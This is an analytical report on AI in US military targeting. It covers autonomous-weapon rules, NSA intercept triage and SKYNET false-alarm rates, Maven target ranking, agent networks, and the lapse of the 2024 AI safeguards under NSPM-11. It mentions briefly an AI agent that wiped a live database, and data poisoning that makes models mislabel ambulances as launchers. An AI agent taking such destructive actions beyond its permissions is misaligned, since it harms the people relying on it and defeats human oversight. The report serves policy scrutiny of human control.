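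The statuses differ most for an aircraft that nobody can identify. An airliner with a broken transponder should be safe from a crew on weapons tight, but a crew on weapons free has permission to shoot it. The law of war still applies, so a crew that recognised the airliner could not lawfully attack it. A commander would normally want to know that no civilian or friendly aircraft were in the area before choosing weapons free.

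Even then, the commander has given permission to people, who can hold their fire when something looks wrong. A gun in automatic mode can comply with "weapons tight" only as well as its software can tell hostile aircraft from unknown ones.

### One judgment for a zone, or one for each shot

A commander who sends the loitering munition into ten square kilometres of desert for forty minutes makes one judgment for the whole area and period. The hardest question about such weapons is whether that single judgment meets the directive's standard as well as a judgment on each dive would.

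The directive's wording and Horowitz's reading of it both favour the commander. The targeting doctrine also recommends making as many decisions as possible before a time-sensitive target appears. A commander with a morning to prepare can study the ground, consult a lawyer and keep the munition away from a nearby village, while an operator with eight seconds to approve a dive can do little more than agree. Ramos's experience supports this side more than he intends, because he was present and had people watching through scopes but still made the wrong decision about a single engagement.

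The opposing argument is that facts change after the commander decides, which is why doctrine requires crews to keep checking the target throughout the engagement. Suppose civilian vehicles cross the desert area at random, one every two hours on average. The chance that at least one appears is about 28 percent over the forty minutes and about 95 percent over six hours. The commander can know these odds in advance, but not where a particular car will be when the munition dives, and proportionality depends partly on the car's position.

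Ramos wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, informed by machines. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where little can confuse a sensor. But a child crouching by the road in a ruined street could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell which. One officer's experience is not enough to prove his claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace this judgment. His more modest point that the setting matters is consistent with Horowitz's view that autonomous weapons suit "cleaner" battlefields.

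One way for a reviewer to decide a given case is to list what a careful operator would check in the last seconds before a dive: the right type of vehicle, no bystanders, no sign of surrender. The reviewer can then ask which of these the commander settled beforehand and which the munition can check itself. If the munition flies over empty sea for half an hour, an operator could add almost nothing, so a single judgment beforehand is about as good as a separate one before each dive. In a town, the commander can settle very little in advance. Unless the munition can reliably recognise bystanders and people surrendering, a single authorisation there would not be the informed decision Horowitz describes, although the directive's wording does not plainly forbid it.

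### What the April 2026 doctrine can authorise

The April 2026 edition's new chapter on the future of targeting discusses systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and "completely autonomous systems," according to the Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. The chapter cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons US forces may need completely autonomous systems.

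"Initiates actions" could mean that software sends a drone to look at a suspicious truck while an officer watches, or that it launches a missile while the officer watches. In the second case, the software is part of an autonomous weapon. The passages that Bloomberg quotes don't settle which meaning the drafters intended, though the sentence about completely autonomous systems suggests that they were not thinking only of surveillance.

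The same edition warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but contains none. It also cautions against depending too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Under an appendix, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, and for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. The Joint Staff described new material on reducing civilian harm as one of the key updates. By then, the department had cut most of the staff at the center that specialises in this work.

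Doctrine can guide how staffs organise their work, influence what schools teach, and give program offices reasons to request particular weapons. It cannot approve a weapon for fielding, waive the senior review, or permit an attack that the law or the rules of engagement forbid. It also does not grant engagement authority, which comes from orders. A commander who read the new chapter and wanted to use a completely autonomous weapon would still need all the same approvals.

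Doctrine could still influence practice considerably. Where the rules of engagement leave open whether a person or a program should start an attack, commanders will look to doctrine for the normal method, which they may depart from only in exceptional circumstances. The current text describes AI-initiated action as something for the future. If a later edition made it the normal method, a commander who wanted a person to start every attack would have to justify the exception.

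## Using AI to sort intelligence and suggest targets

Even when a person starts every attack, software affects what the commander sees before approving it. The software sorts intercepted signals, matches them with images and ranks possible targets.

### From a phone call to an analyst's queue

Signals-intelligence triage is the automated sorting of intercepted communications and emissions to choose what analysts look at first. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, collects far more foreign communications and radar signals than its staff could examine. David Imbordino, who heads its cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that the agency was looking at using AI to "triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). He was describing the agency's general work, not targeting.

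The ACLU of Florida lists a few known uses of AI at the agency, such as language processing, and says outsiders know little more than this. The general stages are easier to describe than the details. In this simplified, invented example, the driver of a missile launcher phones a depot to ask for fuel.

*Collection.* The call enters the system only if a receiver is in range and on the right frequency, or if the agency has access to a network that carries the call. The system misses everything else, including orders the enemy sends by messenger. In some programs, the agency collects in bulk and chooses what to examine later. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) explains that a new event can make old records interesting.

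*Filtering.* Software compares the call with a list of "selectors", which are phone numbers and other identifiers that analysts want to follow. It may use only metadata, such as the two numbers and the time and length of the call. If the driver bought a new SIM card yesterday, nothing matches, and the call is deleted or stored unread. The National Research Council says US law on foreign-intelligence surveillance also requires staff to remove the names of Americans, with some exceptions.

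An NSA program automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. Analysts can then concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. But a search for "fuel" will miss a call if the speaker says "milk" to mean fuel, or speaks a dialect that the software transcribes badly. Dialects are evidently still a problem. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that new regional computing centres would be useful for training models on local dialects in intercepts from the Middle East.

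*Linking devices to people.* A network can identify a SIM card, but not the person holding the phone. Software may infer the user from the voice, the contacts and where the phone is kept overnight. The result tends to leave out other explanations. For example, a driver carrying the phone may have borrowed it from his brother, but the analyst sees only one name beside the number.

*Scoring.* The software gives the call a score, perhaps based on how closely it resembles earlier calls that proved useful. Analysts don't see calls that score below a cut-off. An unusual call can score badly because the training data contained nothing like it. In GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, an NSA researcher warned that algorithms behave unpredictably on unfamiliar data, using facial recognition as an example.

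The analyst starts with the item the AI scored highest and works down the queue until the shift ends, so the items at the bottom may never be opened.

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, promised that the models' output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check", ExecutiveGov reported. He was talking mainly about staying within the law. Analysts can check only what reaches them, so they would miss the driver's call if the filter had already rejected it. People would have to read a random sample of the rejected calls to find out how often that happens.

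### Why most flags can be wrong

Important messages are rare, so even a good filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 intercepted messages are important, and a filter catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The table shows the results for this filter and for one with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
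|---|---|---|
| Important intercepts flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Important intercepts missed | 5 | 5 |
| Unimportant intercepts flagged | 9,999 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | About 9% |
| Time to review every flag at 30 seconds each | 84 hours | 9 hours |

The filter catches nearly everything important, but with the 1 percent false-alarm rate, more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong because unimportant intercepts outnumber important ones 9,999 to 1. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

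The filter is still worth having, because an analyst would have to read about 106 flagged intercepts to find an important one, instead of 10,000 unfiltered ones. But two analysts on eight-hour shifts could review only 1,920 of the 10,094 flags, so the order of the queue would determine which roughly 8,000 they never opened.

A flag like this is a lead that can justify listening to the recording or moving a drone to look at where the call came from. On its own, it falls far short of positive identification and should not put anyone on a target list.

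A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes have different causes from those of the first. Suppose analysts compare every flag with drone video, and this check also catches 95 percent of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the others. About 90 true flags and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be right. A flag that passed both checks would be a much better lead, but still a poor basis for an attack. The second check adds much less if both rely on the same sign, such as a lorry stopping at a fuel depot, because a farmer buying diesel could pass both.

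### SKYNET, an early attempt to score phones

The best-documented American example is in NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides from about 2012 that The Intercept published in May 2015. The slides describe an experiment in finding couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders from phone movements and calling patterns, without listening to the calls.

The analysts began with seven phones that they believed couriers used. For each test they left one out, trained the software on the others and checked whether it could find the missing one among 100,000 randomly chosen phones from Pakistan. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target. Then they ran the software on about 55 million selectors seen in Pakistan. The NSA slides give the false-alarm rate at the setting where the software missed half the known couriers:

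| Method | False-alarm rate | The same rate across 55 million selectors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the couriers' average behaviour | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra training examples from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* drew attention to the estimated 99,000 false alarms. Even the best version of the software would have produced mostly false alarms unless Pakistan had thousands of couriers. If there were 500, it would have flagged about 250 of them along with 4,400 other people, so about 5 percent of the people it flagged would have been couriers. The false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent is also uncertain, because it is based on eight phones out of 100,000, and the analysts tested the software on only seven known couriers.

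The ranking's top 100 contained six selectors that the agency was already monitoring, compared with an average of 0.13 for a random list of the same length. That makes it a fairly good list of phones to investigate, but the overlap does not show that any of them belonged to couriers, including the six already monitored.

The slides labelled Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a member of a terrorist group because of his travel to Peshawar and Lahore, according to the archive's record. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that Zaidan has "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda. Such a method can go wrong because a reporter who visits militants to interview them may well travel like a courier.

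How the agency used the scores is disputed. In February 2016 Ars Technica argued that many innocent people might have died because of them, an argument summarised in the Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. The argument relies partly on a 2014 remark by a former director of both the CIA and the NSA that "we kill people based on metadata". In a comment quoted by ZME Science, the data scientist Patrick Ball objected that the error figures would be worthless if the analysts had trained and tested the software on the same records. The slides show that this objection largely does not apply to the couriers, because the analysts tested the software on each courier after training it on the others, but having only seven couriers is still a problem.

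A sceptical reply reposted on cur.at mocked the idea of a "killer AI" loose in Pakistan. The slides' text describes a search for phones and does not mention strikes. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), which summarises a second set of slides, lists "analytic triage" after the automated analysis, so there was probably another round of sorting before anyone acted. A score could still have led to a strike. The government invoked state secrets to end a lawsuit by another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, and the NSA did not answer SPYSCAPE's question about whether it still used the program. The slides are good evidence that the agency tried to find suspects this way, but they provide little evidence of who died as a result.

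### How Maven combines the sources

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone video automatically, because analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching it. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and signals intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Stanley says that his teams added new signals-intelligence sources during the 2026 campaign against Iran. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the system has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older military systems for analysing data.

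If the driver's call reaches Maven, it might show that a phone was near a certain wood at 1:40 p.m. A satellite image might show fresh tracks leading there, and a drone might film something long under the trees. Image-recognition software compares that shape with the labelled pictures in its training data and draws a yellow box around a possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike areas. If staff proceed with the target, another tool proposes a munition and an aircraft or other platform. Staff can do most of the work on a single screen, from finding a target to matching it with a weapon.

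Comparing sources can expose a mistake. For example, a phone signal placed in a wood is suspect if drone footage of the same spot shows an empty clearing. Under the April 2026 doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, AI is expected to compare data from several platforms "to corroborate veracity of collected information". That works only if the sources are independent. If an old database entry lists a building as a barracks and two later reports copy it, the three matching records can look like separate evidence but amount to one piece.

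Language models let staff ask the system questions in ordinary English. An officer could ask which launchers had moved since midnight and get a written answer instead of searching several databases. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude did this, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), but the Department of War was preparing to replace it after a dispute over the company's terms. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026), released on May 1, names OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among the companies whose models may run on its classified networks.

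A written summary can hide uncertainty that a picture would show. If an analyst's note says "possible launcher, partly covered" and the summary says "launcher", an officer who reads only the summary will be too confident. Officers can avoid this by opening the original before they rely on the summary, but that takes some of the time the tool was meant to save.

### The agent network announced in June 2026

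On June 25, 2026, the department announced a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. An agent is software that carries out tasks for a user, often in several steps. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the underlying technology. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project.

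MeriTalk reports that the agents will also support planning and "predictive targeting". The phrase could mean predicting where a launcher will appear next. Such a prediction would be useful for placing a drone, but it would be a poor reason to attack whatever appeared there.

In the announcement, the department says that "Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. This is plausible under Directive 3000.09's definitions, because an operator who approves a suggested target has selected it.

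The claim that the agents do not select targets is harder to accept if "select" has its ordinary meaning. Suppose the agents find 200 possible targets and present three. The commander chooses among the three, but the agents have excluded the other 197. "Does not strike" is much clearer than "does not select", and a commander who wants to control the choice needs a way to see what the agents left out.

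It is also unclear how reliable the agents will be. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a July 2025 argument by Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, that some tasks are too complex for a language model to do correctly because it does a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces. The argument is weaker for a system of agents, which can split a task into steps and use ordinary programs for the arithmetic. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that he had seen agents finish weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. But he also mentioned a company whose agent wiped a live database, and said the danger was a confident agent running without a log or a responsible human.

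The department may struggle to provide that supervision. A defence intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge. The Department of Defense said personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, by late June. That platform is separate from Maven, and many of its agents do office work, but the number gives an idea of how much an auditor would have to track.

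The department promises "rigorous testing" of the agent network, but its release includes no test results. On November 18, the office that leads the project became the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programs continue under the new name, according to a notice in Soldier Systems Daily (2026).

### Plenty of speed figures, few accuracy figures

Officials readily discuss Maven's speed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley, speaking at a September 2026 conference, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. That is about 342 a day, within the CSIS estimate, quoted by Newsmax, of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down.

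| Claim | Date | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war | Reported March 2026 | Whether the targets were equally good |
| Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | Reported March 2026 | How many were correct, and how many people reviewed them |
| Targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds" | May 2026 | Which steps the seconds include |
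| Coordinating targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours | May 2026 | How much of the change is due to AI |

The first two claims come from Tom's Hardware and the others from Stanley. A thousand recommendations an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. If people spent 30 seconds on each, more than eight would have to work without a break to keep up.

Older counts of Maven's users are badly out of date. Tom's Hardware still reported more than 20,000 in March 2026, while Harper quotes a senior official who put the number at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg also ordered in March that Maven become a permanent program with its own budget line by the end of September. A test from before this expansion may be a poor guide to the software that staff now use.

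The best-known accuracy figure for Maven comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg News report, which said that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, which did much worse in snow. Maven has since gained new models and data, so it has probably improved, but there is no public figure for how much. Stanley told Congress in May that advanced AI can sift large datasets "often more accurately" than an analyst working alone, but gave no number. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how Maven had performed in Iran.

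The Tom's Hardware article, as reposted by SoylentNews, cites an "error propagation" rate of 25 percent under variable conditions and attributes it to CSIS. The article does not specify what the researchers tested, so the figure cannot be treated as Maven's error rate.

The count of 13,000 strikes measures how much US forces attacked, not how often they were right. A useful accuracy figure would give both misses and false alarms for a specific kind of target, terrain and weather. Independent testers could produce such a figure, but the same article cites a Brennan Center finding that Hegseth halved the staff of the department's operational test office.

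Some human checks are disappearing from the earlier stages. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, a former head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, which no human would help produce or distribute. A person may still approve any strike that follows, but could be the first to question whether the intelligence is right.

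### How a ranking shapes a strike that a person approves

Suppose Maven finds 200 possible targets, an officer sees the top forty, and there are enough aircraft to attack ten. The officer studies and approves each of the ten. tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, which relays a Reuters report, gives Palantir's position that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. That is true of these ten, but the ranking also did much to determine what US forces attack.

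Part of the software's influence on targeting decisions comes from the intelligence it lacks. Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2026 that valuable intelligence remains stuck in disconnected systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*. If one of those systems records that a clinic moved into a warehouse last month, the targeting software can still list the warehouse near the top as a supply depot. The officer reviewing the list would not see that the clinic's record was missing, because the software never received it.

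The order in which AI ranks targets also matters. The analyst Peter Layton, whose work The Cove summarises, argues that AI is biased towards what is easy to count and towards easier targets over harder ones. A truck parked in the open gives a clear image and scores high, while a command post hidden in a cellar gives a few ambiguous radio signals and scores low, even though destroying it might do far more to end the fighting. An officer who picks the ten highest scores will therefore attack trucks, and those strikes could all be lawful and accurate without meeting the commander's stated priority.

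A proposal from the Belfer Center would have AI agents help set priorities on the joint target list as conditions change. A commander can approve that list as a whole, so agents that reordered it could affect hundreds of strikes at once. Staff could limit this risk by setting the weights used to rank targets themselves and recording every target the agents moved up or down.

The confidence score may be the most misleading item on the screen. In the fictional Australian case, the commander has a recommendation marked 0.94. The score may only be the software's estimate that an object looks like a launcher, but a commander could misread it as a 94 percent chance that the target is lawful.

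Even that estimate can be badly wrong in the field. Suppose the score was accurate on test images in which half the vehicles were launchers. In a district where only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the same evidence would imply about a 14 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher. The software recognises launchers as well as before, but there are many more lorries for it to mistake for them, as with the unimportant intercepts in the triage example.

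The score also omits the age of the image, the model version and the data source. The Cove article suggests that operators read out the model's identifier and any warning about the data along with the score, and that the commander acknowledge each item before authorising the strike. Adding the date of the newest image would also help. If Kevin Baker is right about the school in Minab, the software could have given a high score to an outdated identification of the site.

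## Which rules apply to software that suggests targets but fires nothing

An officer who picks ten targets from Maven's top forty is using software that Directive 3000.09 did not require any senior official to approve. The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", which covers a program that ranks targets on a screen but fires nothing. The exclusion applies whatever share of the targets the program suggests.

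Whether the directive's requirements apply therefore depends more on where the code runs than on what it does. The Department of Defense directive requires realistic testing, operator training and a legal review if the Army puts target-recognition code in a loitering munition, but not if it puts the same code on a server at headquarters.

Much of the directive would be a poor fit for software that only ranks targets, because the software carries out no attack that it could break off and has no search area to stay inside. But the requirements to test the software and give operators controls they can understand would still suit it quite well.

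### When a tool and a weapon become one system

The exclusion is harder to apply if the tool sends targets straight to a weapon. Suppose a ranking program at headquarters has a link to an armed drone, which attacks whatever coordinates it receives. The arrangement could work in several ways:

| After the software names a target | Who selects it | Best reading of the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| An officer reads the list and enters the coordinates in the drone's own controls | The officer | A semi-autonomous weapon and a separate tool |
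| The officer taps "approve" and the software sends the coordinates | The officer | A semi-autonomous weapon, which may include the tool |
| The software sends the coordinates unless the officer objects within 20 seconds | The software | One autonomous weapon, operator-supervised if 20 seconds is long enough to prevent unacceptable damage |
| The software sends the coordinates at once | The software | One autonomous weapon |

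If an officer lets the 20 seconds run out, the software has selected the target. The program and the drone should then count as one weapon system, but the directive doesn't settle this, just as it doesn't for an AI agent that orders a drone to strike. This gap may grow because, according to Just Security, individual weapons could become parts of a larger network of connected platforms, with much of the autonomy outside the weapon itself.

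The "approve" button makes it unclear whether the tool is part of the weapon or a separate product. The directive's rules on testing, controls and training apply to the tool only if it is part of the weapon. Senior review is unnecessary in either case, because an officer selects each target. A program office has a reason to call the tool a separate product, and the directive's text gives a reviewer little basis to object.

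A software update could also replace the "approve" button with the 20-second countdown. That would make an existing weapon autonomous, so the update should normally trigger a senior review. But the people who change the tool may not own the drone. The chief digital and AI officer, whose office announced the agent network in June, is not among the officials who must submit weapons for review. The drone's owner would need to learn of the update and recognise that it made the weapon autonomous.

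### What does apply, and how firmly

Other rules still apply to a tool that the directive doesn't cover. Most of them concern its users, the data that goes into it or its security.

| Rule | Force | What it does about a target-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war and rules of engagement | Bind the commander and crew in every strike | Require enough reason to believe that the target is lawful, wherever the suggestion came from |
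| AI Ethical Principles and Responsible AI strategy | Bind weapon programs through the directive; rest on weaker authority for other AI | Call for testing, human responsibility and an understanding of how the tool works |
| Intelligence-oversight rules | Bind the department's intelligence staff | Limit the collecting, keeping and sharing of information about "US persons" |
| NSPM-11's testing requirement | Binds the department | Requires testing but sets no accuracy threshold |
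| Security rules | Bind the department and, through contracts, its suppliers | Protect the tool against tampering and leaks |

The intelligence-oversight rules, which include Executive Order 12333 and DoD Manual 5240.01, mainly protect the privacy of "US persons", a term that covers citizens and permanent residents, among others. They offer little protection to a foreign lorry driver whose phone calls enter the system, and they don't address whether the software has identified him correctly.

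NSPM-11 mentions privacy protections only for "American citizens". EPIC, a privacy advocacy group in Washington, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that constitutional and privacy rights also protect noncitizens who are US persons. The memorandum can't remove those rights, since agencies must carry it out consistently with the law, but an official who read only the memorandum could overlook them.

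The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" for AI across the national security agencies. It gave the department and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods to the White House. The methods would then be published only "where appropriate", so the department could comply without telling the public how it tests a ranking tool.

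The security rules are more detailed. *CMMC For AI?* (Ferraro, 2026) explains that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders a security framework for AI that the department buys. The framework must address threats including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that a model misclassifies things, for example by adding pictures of ambulances labelled as launchers. Another rule took effect on September 8, 2026. It requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*), but neither rule would catch an unintentional error in an old database.

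In October the department also issued contract terms requiring language models to put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a supplier has 15 business days to answer a written notice about a faulty output. At the pace of the Iran campaign, US forces would strike about 7,000 targets in that time. The terms may not apply to targeting tools. They are based on a White House budget office memo that does not apply to national security systems, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) found no indication of how the department's guidance treats those systems.

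### The ethical principles after January 2026

The 2020 principles call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They refer to the department's "AI capabilities" in general, so they cover a ranking tool as well as a weapon. Under "responsible", personnel must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the directive's standard for weapons. Under "traceable", the relevant staff must understand the technology and its data sources. A tool arguably fails this requirement if it can't show an officer why it ranked a name third.

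The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway is the department's plan for putting the principles into practice. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with both the principles and the plan. No equally firm rule requires this of other AI. The principles rest on a secretary's memorandum, which a later secretary can withdraw.

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on January 9. Defense One (2026) gives the title of one section as "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the days of "equitable AI" were gone and that, "effective immediately", responsible AI would mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities" used securely and within the law.

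Those statements redefine a term, but they don't expressly withdraw the 2020 memorandum. Federal auditors still asked project officials about the related 2021 tenets for their October 2026 report, and the directive still cites the principles and the Pathway. All five principles probably still bind weapon programs. For other AI, they probably remain formally in force but have little support from senior leaders, and "equitable" is the weakest of the five.

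The word "equitable" covers more than the diversity policies Hegseth was attacking. The principle calls for deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. If speech software garbles one region's dialect, it may link people from that region to the wrong phone calls more often than people from elsewhere. This is both a bias and an error, so the software is not "objectively truthful" either. A program office should test for it under both the old wording and the new.

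### What NSPM-11 took away

Until June 2026, a presidential policy governed much of the AI that the directive leaves out. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum-25 along with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework left AI in weapons to Directive 3000.09 and governed other AI in "national security systems". By statute, these include systems involved in intelligence or in the command and control of forces, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The framework therefore covered both signals-intelligence triage and target ranking.

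Several of its limits bore directly on targeting:

- Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by the trained staff responsible for such estimates.
- They could not circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a warning that readers would recognise.
- Using AI to label someone a known or suspected terrorist counted as "high-impact" if the label could affect that person's safety or liberty. So did tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military action.

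Before a high-impact use, an agency had to write down the tool's purpose and risks, test it in a realistic setting and train its operators on how it could fail. Reviewers from outside the development team had to evaluate the tool where practicable. If the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the tool.

A program like SKYNET, which scored phones to find al-Qaeda couriers, would have counted as high-impact if its scores informed decisions about people's safety. A ranking of missile launchers was not on the list of high-impact uses. It would have qualified only under a broader test, if it was the "principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to safety or human rights. An agency could have argued that the principal basis was the drone video rather than the ranking.

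The framework was also fairly easy to suspend. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days. Agencies had until April 22, 2025, to begin following the practices. By then the Trump administration had been in office for three months, so officials who had not written the framework had to apply most of it.

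NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but the framework states that it fulfills a section of that memorandum, so NSPM-11 almost certainly rescinded it too. EPIC reads NSPM-11 the same way and objects that nothing comparable replaced the framework.

Maven was due to begin sending commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence by June 2026, the same month that the presidential requirement to put a warning label on AI reports lapsed. The department may still label these reports, and the "traceable" principle supports doing so, but commanders can no longer count on it.

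### The replacement policy

NSPM-11 required the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the director of the White House budget office to issue a new policy on governing AI in these systems within 90 days, by September 3. In early December there was no sign of a published policy, but the committee may have issued one only inside the government. A user of a targeting tool can ask their agency's chief AI officer whether a policy exists.

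*National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which the president issued about a week after NSPM-11, sets the committee's structure and covers principles for cybersecurity. It is not the missing policy, which is supposed to govern how agencies use AI.

The new policy could restore some of the old safeguards. The White House asked for it to be consistent, "to the extent appropriate", with the rules for civilian agencies, naming the budget office's memo M-25-21. That memo has its own high-impact category and minimum practices, including testing before use. But the qualifier gives the drafters wide discretion, and NSPM-11's overall purpose is to speed adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

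### A wrong name near the top of the list

Suppose software ranks forty men as likely members of missile crews. The third man on the list, Karim, is a shopkeeper whose brother borrowed his phone for a week and used it to call a fuel depot. The software attributed the calls to Karim. A drone follows the phone to Karim's house and films a man of about the right age. An officer proposes a strike.

Critics of the current rules would point out that the software that ranked Karim third needed no senior review, even though no drone would have gone to his street without that ranking. They would add that the old safeguards for labelling people as threats are gone. Annett and Giordano argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the department's wider AI push is changing who has the authority to make decisions. In Karim's case, some of that authority has moved to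 the people who decided how the software links phones to names.

Officially, the commander is still responsible. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as preserving clear lines of accountability. An informant could also have supplied Karim's name, and informants don't need approval from three senior officials. On this view, special rules for software would delay tools that find real launchers or warn a commander about a clinic next door.

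The commander's duties give Karim some protection, because positive identification takes more than a high ranking from the software. An officer who asks what connects Karim to a missile crew should find that all the evidence depends on one phone. The video adds little, because the drone found the house by following that phone, so the strike should stop at that point.

But that depends on the officer asking and on the system being able to provide the answer. If the screen shows only a score of 0.91 and "four sources", a careful officer might reasonably believe that four independent reports point to Karim, and being responsible for the strike would not help the officer find the mistake. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, so this commander could act lawfully and still kill the wrong man.

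The comparison with an informant is only partly right. A handler can judge an informant's record and motives, and one informant supplies relatively few names. Software with a faulty rule for linking phones to people can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of files overnight.

Senior review might not have saved Karim either. Officials who approved the software a year earlier would never have seen his name. They could have asked how often it attributes a phone to the wrong person, but so could an ordinary tester. If four of the forty names are wrong and staff catch three of them, one wrongly listed man remains on each list. Halving the software's errors would reduce that to one man for every two lists. Staff could do the same by catching seven wrong names in eight instead of three in four, but that would be difficult if the software kept producing lists faster.

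The critics are therefore right about the gap. The objection about delay is strongest against sending every tool and every major update to three senior officials, which could hold up useful software for months. Measuring how often a tool names the wrong person, and showing officers which records support each name, would take much less time. A waiver like the one in the 2024 framework could deal with emergencies.

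Someone also has to correct the record that links Karim to the phone calls. Otherwise, even if this officer rejects the strike, a different officer could see Karim third on the list again tomorrow.

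## Checking that the human decision is a real one

Two officers might each see the shopkeeper Karim third on the target list. One glances at Karim's score and approves the strike. The other studies the evidence for ten minutes, believes it, and approves the strike. An official could say that a human was in the loop in both cases, and the log entries would be identical. Directive 3000.09 offers no way to tell these decisions apart, so an inspector has to examine the conditions in which the officers made them.

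### What an inspector would look for

A real decision needs time, training, authority to refuse, a record, and information that does not come from the machine. These conditions follow fairly directly from Horowitz's account of appropriate judgment as an informed decision that a person can answer for, though the directive does not list them.

An inspector should take a sample of approvals and measure how long each approver had the file open. The average can mislead, because an officer may spend forty minutes on one target and then approve the next thirty with little review. It is a bad sign if approval times shrink as the queue grows, or if a warehouse beside a market gets no more time than a lone launcher in the desert.

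*Independent information.* Before the approval, somebody should have looked at information that the software neither supplied nor selected. The inspector can check this by tracing every item in the target's file to its origin. The decision fails if every item goes back to one old database entry, or if analysts looked only at the picture the software chose. The Cove suggests that staff tag an AI recommendation when a partner country supplied it, when nobody knows where the training data came from, or when programmers have recently updated the model. The tag would not stop the strike, but it would require fuller documentation and could prompt a review afterwards.

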